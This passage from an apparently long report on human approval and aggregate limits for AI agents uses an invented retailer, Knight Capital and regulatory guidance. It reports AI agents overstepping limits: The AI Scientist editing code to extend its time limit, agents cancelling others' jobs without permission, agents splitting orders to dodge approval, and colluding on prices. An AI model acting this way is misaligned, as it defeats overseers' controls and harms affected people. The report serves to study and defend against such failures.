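- what staff could restore, by when, and when they last tested the backup;
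- what happens if she refuses or waits for a week.

The sample does most of the work. Suppose the matching rule is badly wrong and 5% of the pairs are really two different people. If she examines 60 pairs carefully, the chance that she finds at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

If the rule is working normally and only 1 pair in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 6%. Her check would therefore protect customers from a faulty rule but do almost nothing for the 40 or so real customers whom the agent would delete anyway. Those customers depend on the recovery system. She should know this when she approves, or she may think her check protects them too.

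For Action B, the head of marketing should see the finished emails that a few randomly chosen customers would receive. A template that says "insert address here" looks harmless even if the software will insert one customer's address into another's message. The request should also state the number of recipients. It needn't include the agent's full reasoning, which takes a long time to read and may persuade the approver of something false.

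An approver also needs enough time and the authority to refuse. If the head of marketing has promised the chief executive that the email will go out at noon, an approver who receives the request at 11:58 can't realistically review or refuse it. The approval should expire after a short period, or sooner if the list, the message or the state of the backup changes.

### Guidance from Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

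Governments and regulators have started to ask for such approval steps. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The authority asks organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recognises that people may trust a system too much when it has performed well in the past.

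The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators around the world, gave banks and other financial firms more detailed advice in its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB distinguishes several forms of human oversight. A person may approve every decision, which the FSB thinks might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. A person may instead step in only when needed, or set the agent's limits and let it work within them. Firms can also give staff a way to stop the system and customers a way to appeal.

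The draft suggests listing the actions that an agent may never take and those that need approval. Transactions above a set value could need one or two approvers. Firms could also deny agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each transaction. At the retailer, this would prevent the agent from paying anyone by mistake, but the agent could then only suggest refunds, which would have to wait for a person to issue them.

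The FSB's draft says that oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their decisions, investigating anyone who always approves an agent's recommendations, and having people who didn't design the system monitor it after launch. The incentive matters a great deal, though few companies would think of it. If the retailer measures its approvers by how many requests they clear in an hour, they will learn to approve quickly.

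The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports three changes:

- Firms should set clear triggers, based on risk, for when an agent must seek human approval.
- The FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses.
- The FSB dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

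According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the level of oversight depends on the importance and risk of each use and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The FSB leaves each firm to define what triggers approval. That is sensible for an international body whose advice isn't binding, but two banks could follow the same advice and require approval for very different payments.

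A good record is a less reliable guide to an agent's future behavior than to an employee's. A manager who has approved a new employee's refunds for six months without finding a mistake can reasonably stop checking them. An agent with the same record may behave differently next week, because its actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, as the FSB notes in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A retailer that relaxes approval because of an agent's good record should restore it whenever the agent's tools or prompts change.

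Security agencies in the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, have warned that governance designed for people doesn't always work for autonomous agents (quoted in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*). Two-person authorisation, for example, relies partly on each person's fear of losing a job or going to prison, which an agent serving as the second approver doesn't have.

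### Whether people notice the mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid.

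Experts are also misled by wrong suggestions, though less often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group was right only 20% of the time and the very experienced group 46%. An approver at the retailer is in a similar position, because each request comes with the agent's view that the action is a good idea.

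Some participants in the Magentic-UI study behaved this way. One noticed that the agent was checking aquarium ticket prices on an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. The same participant felt confident leaving tasks running in the background because the system seemed to have many safeguards. Approval gates may therefore make people less careful elsewhere.

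Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. This fits Huang and Zhou's description of *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many requests click "approve" by reflex, but it doesn't prove it, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if that share were for sensible actions. To tell whether approvers are being careful, a company has to know which requests they should have refused. The retailer could plant a few harmful requests each week, with the gate set to block them whatever the approver decides, and record how many the approver refuses.

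Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) suggests that many people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which can be reasonable when they can restore the code. It wouldn't work for an email to 40,000 people, because the email would be sent before anyone could interrupt.

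The same study estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through Anthropic's service for developers were irreversible. A language model classified the calls, often with little information about the surrounding system, and about half of the activity was software engineering, so the share could be much higher in a business that writes to customers all day. If the 0.8% figure applied to the retailer's 2,000 daily calls, 16 a day would be irreversible. Staff could spend almost half an hour on each in the seven hours they would need for the requests from Waghmare and Sufi's session guard.

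### Fewer approvals or more

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that systems which retain some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit, though the balance also depends on the task and on how people are involved. A company might add that nobody can list in advance every action that needs careful review. If a person sees every consequential action, they might notice something strange, and somebody is clearly responsible for each decision.

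The case for fewer approvals is that attention is limited. Suppose a filter sends a share f of the harmful actions to a person, who recognises and refuses a share c of those. Then

$$\text{share of harmful actions stopped} = f \times c$$

If a tired approver sees everything, f is 1 but c might be only 0.3. If a filter sends far fewer requests and the approver examines each one properly, c might rise to 0.8. The filter gives better protection if f is above 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38.

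Sending only flagged actions to a careful approver could stop more attacks than having a tired person look at everything, but only if the filter flags enough of them. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the rule based on high severity paused 9 of the 29 attack actions, or 31%. With a careful approver it would stop about 25%, which is worse than the tired person reviewing everything. Anthropic has tested a classifier that replaces most permission requests in Claude Code, and it missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A filter with that miss rate, combined with a careful approver, would stop about 66%. The values of c, the share of harmful requests an approver catches, are invented, so the retailer would have to measure its own with planted requests.

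Fatigue can also make small actions not worth checking. In the earlier example, checking an $80 refund cost 50 cents and saved an average of 80 cents if staff caught half of the mistakes. If fatigue reduced this to a quarter, the check would save only 40 cents, and the retailer would lose an average of 10 cents per check.

Experiments with simulated users suggest that an agent can complete more tasks if it interrupts its user at a few well-chosen points. Mozannar and colleagues tested the prototype on 162 research questions. It completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model that had seen a person's plan for each question. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks. These requests don't account for all of the gain, because the simulated user could also improve the plan and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The result is only indirect evidence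 about approval, because giving help is easier than spotting a harmful action that looks normal.

On balance, fewer and better-informed approvals seem the better choice for the retailer, but only if something other than a person's attention limits the harm from actions that nobody approves. Huang and Zhou give the example of the coding agent Codex, which can work without asking because an isolated environment limits the damage it can do. The retailer's caps on refunds and deletions limit harm in the same way. Where no such limit is possible, as with an agent that has an unrestricted command line on a live system, the harm from a missed action could far outweigh the time an approver would spend, so the argument for asking about every consequential command is much stronger.

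Even then, the retailer should try to reduce the need for approval requests before it hires more people to answer them. If staff approve the same kind of mailing 200 times without a refusal, and also catch the harmful requests that the retailer plants as tests, the retailer can use what those 200 had in common to define a standard change. If staff approve the planted requests too, the approval step wasn't protecting anybody, and the retailer should redesign the request or remove the agent's ability to send such mailings.

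## Harm from many actions taken together

An approver can judge every request correctly and still let harm through, because some harm appears only when actions add up. This can happen in three ways:

- *Repetition* is a small error made many times. One mistaken refund of $80 hardly matters, but a thousand of them cost $80,000.
- *Sequence* is a series of steps that are harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose the retailer's agent changes the delivery address on an account because a caller asks it to, then replaces a laptop that the caller reports missing. If the caller isn't the customer, the agent has given a laptop to a thief.
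- *Interaction* occurs when several agents affect one another, so that the group does damage that none of them would do alone.

### A small error repeated

Suppose each of the agent's 2,000 daily tool calls has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. A reviewer looking at a single call would probably accept that. Over a year, though, the expected number of harmful calls is

$$2{,}000 \times 365 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 73$$

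If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one harmful call on a given day is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2{,}000} \approx 18\%$$

An agent's errors often aren't independent, because a new model version or a faulty rule can affect many calls at once. Suppose instead that a fault appears on 1 day in 500 and makes 5% of that day's calls harmful. The average is still 1 harmful call in 10,000, but the harmful calls all fall on the days with the fault.

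| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful calls in a year | 73 | 73 |
| Chance of at least one on a given day | 18% | 0.2% |
| Average number on a day that has any | About 1 | About 100 |
| Chance of a 30-day trial with none | 0.2% | 94% |

A month without harm would be strong evidence against the 1 in 10,000 figure if errors were independent. With a shared fault it would be almost worthless. The correlation doesn't have to be large, because it multiplies the variance in the daily number of harmful calls by

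$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

where n is the number of calls and ρ is the correlation between any two calls on the same day. In this example ρ is only about 0.05, but with 2,000 calls the variance is about 100 times larger.

Repetition also affects severity. If the agent issues 200 refunds a day and 1 in 50 is a mistake, the retailer loses $320 a day, or about $117,000 a year. Each mistaken refund is Negligible on the retailer's thresholds, but the yearly total is more than ten times the threshold for Catastrophic. The retailer may still accept this loss, but it should base that decision on the yearly figure.

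Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, retell a real example involving The AI Scientist, an agent that writes and runs its own experiments. Saving one copy of its progress would have been sensible, but in one run the agent changed its code to save a copy at every step, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

### Knight Capital

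On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because its software repeated one mistake millions of times. DeepMind's outside reviewers cited this loss, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades to determine when the function should stop, but didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function.

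When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. The old function started and could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. Within about 45 minutes, Knight had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

These figures average out to about 100 shares and a loss of $115 per trade. A reviewer checking each trade individually would have had little reason to stop any of them, but together they were large enough to move prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors also paid or received the wrong price.

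Knight had some limits, but none that could stop the router:

- A limit on prices didn't apply to these orders, which had arrived before the market opened.
- No program compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to any automatic control.
- The main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades, relied on people to notice a problem and didn't display the limits.

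If the positions grew steadily, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second. A program could have rejected further orders at that point, faster than any employee could have reacted.

Staff also had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began making the same mistake.

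Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### The market access rule, applied to an agent

That rule, 15c3-5, dates from November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or give their customers such access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that these firms must have controls designed to systematically limit their financial exposure. The left column below follows the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), and the right column gives an equivalent for the retailer's refunds.

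| What the broker must do | Equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, over a pre-set credit or capital limit | Reject refunds above $300 a month for one customer or $20,000 a day in total |
| Reject orders of excessive price or size, singly or "over a short period of time" | Reject any refund of $100 or more, and pause after 40 refunds in an hour |
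| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Reject a second refund for the same item |
| Keep the financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control | Enforce the limits in a program that neither the agent nor its supplier can change |
| Review the controls at least once a year, with a certificate from the chief executive | Test the limits every year, with a senior manager's signature |

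The first row is an *aggregate limit*, a cap on the combined effect of many actions that a program checks before it allows the next one. The program has to count actions that are still under way. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders the firm had sent but not completed. If the retailer's payment system took an hour to confirm each refund and the limit counted only confirmed refunds, the agent could exceed the limit by an hour's worth of refunds.

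Agents that can create other agents need a further rule. In a personal response to the FSB consultation, the software architect Ramasamy Seranthaiya proposes that sub-agents should inherit their parent's limits, so that an agent can't gain permissions by creating another. When a limit applies to a total, sub-agents also have to share their parent's allowance. If ten sub-agents each had their own $20,000 limit, the retailer could lose $200,000 in a day.

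The rule had applied to Knight for about a year before the accident, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but didn't broadly consider whether it could stop erroneous orders that had other causes. An aggregate limit works even when nobody has foreseen the cause, but someone still has to identify which totals to limit.

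### Steps that are harmless alone

Aggregate limits don't help much with the stolen laptop, because the thief needs only one change of address and one replacement. A program needs a record of the first step when it checks the second. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard keeps such a record for data that an agent has read. Reviewing a complete record of the steps isn't always enough, since the three language models in Owiredu-Ashley's study graded none of the escalating chains as escalating.

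A limit on single actions can lead an agent to split one action into several. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with one agent that tries to keep products in stock and another that tries to save cash. The cash agent starts sending every order above $10,000 to the chief financial officer for approval. The stock agent responds by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999. Every purchase is within the rules, but the company loses its bulk discounts and the officer never sees the orders. A program could catch this by adding up a week's orders to each supplier and applying the approval threshold to the total.

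### Agents that affect one another

The two agents in that example also show how interaction can cause harm when each agent is doing what its owner asked. A similar problem could arise at this report's invented retailer. Suppose the support agent sends a replacement whenever a parcel is late, and a warehouse agent packs replacements first, which makes other parcels late. If 10 parcels are late to begin with and each replacement delays r others, the eventual number of late parcels is

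$$10 + 10r + 10r^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-r} \quad \text{if } r < 1$$

When r is 0.5, 20 parcels are late in total, and when r is 0.9, 100 are. If r is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until the warehouse runs out of stock or somebody intervenes. The value of r depends on both agents and on how busy the warehouse is, so the retailer can't find it by testing the support agent alone.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a more general version of this point. It calls a system unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. It then describes two agents, one that never requests a program and another that always stops when alone. Each is safe in isolation, but the system containing both is unsafe because agents can send each other messages. A company therefore has to test its agents together, which quickly becomes impractical, since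 ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more.

Reid and colleagues suggest a practical way to choose the tests. They list six ways groups of agents fail, including errors that spread from agent to agent, misunderstandings, and agents that agree with one another too readily. The company starts with simulations, then runs the agents in isolation from live systems, then tries a small pilot, and moves on only when it has enough evidence from the current stage. One test is to plant a single error and measure how its cost grows. In their example, an agent misreads sales of 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents buy materials, book overtime and hire trucks to match. The method covers only agents that one organisation controls. The paper gives guidance but no measurements, so a company can't learn from it how common any of the six failures is.

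*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured some failures using 15 kinds of simulation. In one, three agents sold identical goods for ten rounds and could message each other, but nobody told them to cooperate. Prices rose or stayed high in 1 of 5 runs with basic instructions, in none of 5 when the instructions recommended long-term thinking, and in 3 of 5 when they also gave the agents a patient personality. Such collusion is possible, but five runs per condition are too few to show that the personality caused it.

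In another simulation, three agents needed 30 hours of computing time in total, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent could move another to the front of the queue. When moving another agent was free, two agents tended to help each other and use all 20 cheap hours, leaving the third unable to finish. An $80 fee made this collusion less frequent. Across their experiments, the researchers found that warnings against collusion or unfairness often weren't enough, which supports changing what agents can do as well as what their instructions say.

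Instructions worked better in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). The paper compared teams in which each agent served a different person with a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. In a simulated clinic, the agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook any patients they displaced. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5% of cases, and the single agent in 84.3%. Three extra instructions, such as to book before ending the call, raised the teams' success rate to 95.3%. A likely reason instructions worked better here than in Huang and colleagues' market is that the clinic's agents gained nothing by ignoring them, while the market's sellers earned more at high prices.

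Teams also did badly when they shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the single agent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. (Claude Sonnet 5, from the same developer as Opus 5, judged whether the agents had permission.) Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a company that measured only the total could miss the harm to people whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk.

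These experiments mostly measured lost performance, but groups of agents have also caused serious harm outside simulations. In July 2026, many AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face together, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

One of the 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described multi-agent systems as more of a catalyst for other risks than a separate risk. This view suits hazard analysis quite well. When the retailer adds a second agent, its list of hazards can stay the same, but analysts have to look for new causes of each hazard.

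### Choosing which actions to add up

Environmental assessors face the same problem, because a river may survive the waste from one factory but not from ten. *Cumulative effects assessment* considers a project together with everything else that affects the same part of the environment. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) describes the steps. Assessors choose what they want to protect, such as a fish population, and estimate how much the project would add to the pressure on it. They then list other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions within a chosen area and period, and collect data on how the population has changed. This helps them judge whether the fish can withstand the combined pressure.

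The retailer could do this for its customers' records. The other actions would include deletions by staff, and perhaps a move to a new database planned for the autumn. Past deletions matter because the harm may build up without a large loss on any one day. If the agent deletes 100 records a day and 1 in 1,000 is a mistake, it wrongly deletes a real customer's record about once every ten days. Comparing the database with yesterday's copy will show almost no damage, but over a year the agent wrongly deletes about 37 customers' records.

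The method's known weakness is in setting boundaries, including the period to assess. The expected loss is 0.1 customers over a day, 37 over a year and 183 over five years, and an assessor who wants the project to go ahead can choose the shortest period. IAIA's *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (2019), a review of a decade of research, found that concepts, official guidance and methods remained weak in many regions. A Canadian presentation by Nine Degrees Consulting (2025) still listed clearer boundaries and clearer rules on which other projects to include among the improvements needed. *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the old problems persist and that practice varies between offices of the same agency.

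American law now allows quite narrow boundaries for environmental reviews. In 2025, the Supreme Court ruled on the review of a proposed railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the agency didn't have to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects separate from the railway in time or place. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, add that agencies needn't analyse projects outside their control. Narrow boundaries make reviews shorter and more predictable, but an effect that several projects cause together may not be covered by any review.

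A company has more freedom to choose its own boundaries. The retailer could start from what it wants to protect and count every deletion from the customer database, whoever makes it. How long each deletion counts could depend on whether the harm is reversible. A wrongly deleted record would count until staff restored it. Permanent losses would stay in the total indefinitely, so ten years of small ones would count as much as one large one.

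A single company cannot always see the combined effect of many companies' actions. In its response to the FSB consultation, the advocacy group Better Markets warns that firms using similar models may all buy or sell at the same time. It cites the October 2025 crash in cryptocurrency prices, when simultaneous sales by algorithms led to about $19.3 billion in forced sales. Each firm could have stayed within its own limits, so Better Markets wants regulators to monitor the whole sector.

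### The useful work that limits stop

A limit on totals has to leave room for ordinary work. The retailer's agent normally refunds about $16,000 a day, so a cap of $20,000 rarely delays refunds. But it allows a loss of up to $20,000 in a day, which the retailer considers Catastrophic. A cap of $10,000 would make about 75 customers wait every day and would still allow a Catastrophic loss. Neither cap prevents mistakes that replace correct refunds without increasing the total, so the retailer would still have to check a sample of refunds.

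Rate limits can be tighter. The agent issues about 20 refunds an hour, so pausing it after 40 in an hour would limit a burst of mistaken refunds to about $3,200 before a manager reviewed them. If a faulty product led 300 customers to ask for refunds in one hour, 260 of them would have to wait for the manager to lift the pause. The delay would be minor if the manager responded within ten minutes.

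The same limit would be a bad idea for freezing accounts. If thieves attacked 300 accounts at once, a limit of 40 freezes an hour would leave 260 of them unprotected after the first hour. The retailer should instead alert a manager when the rate of freezes is high, but let the agent continue.

Limits on sequences are the most likely to stop useful work, because honest customers often take the same steps as thieves. Someone who has just moved house may well change her address and report a missing parcel on the same day. Suppose this happens six times a day, and one thief a month uses the same steps to steal a $900 laptop. Blocking the combination would turn away about 180 honest customers a month. Having staff check each case at 50 cents apiece would cost about $90 a month, and would save $450 on average if they caught half the thefts.

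A thief who knew the rule covered 24 hours could wait until the next day. Extending the rule to 30 days would close this gap, but if it then caught 40 honest customers a day, the checks would cost $600 a month and would no longer be worthwhile. The retailer should therefore reserve sequence rules for combinations that are rare in honest use or could do severe harm, such as reading a customer's private notes and then emailing someone else.

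Reid and colleagues also acknowledge that tight controls reduce the benefits of using agents, while loose ones could allow a catastrophe. An agent may also treat a limit as an obstacle to its task. When The AI Scientist's experiments ran over their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.
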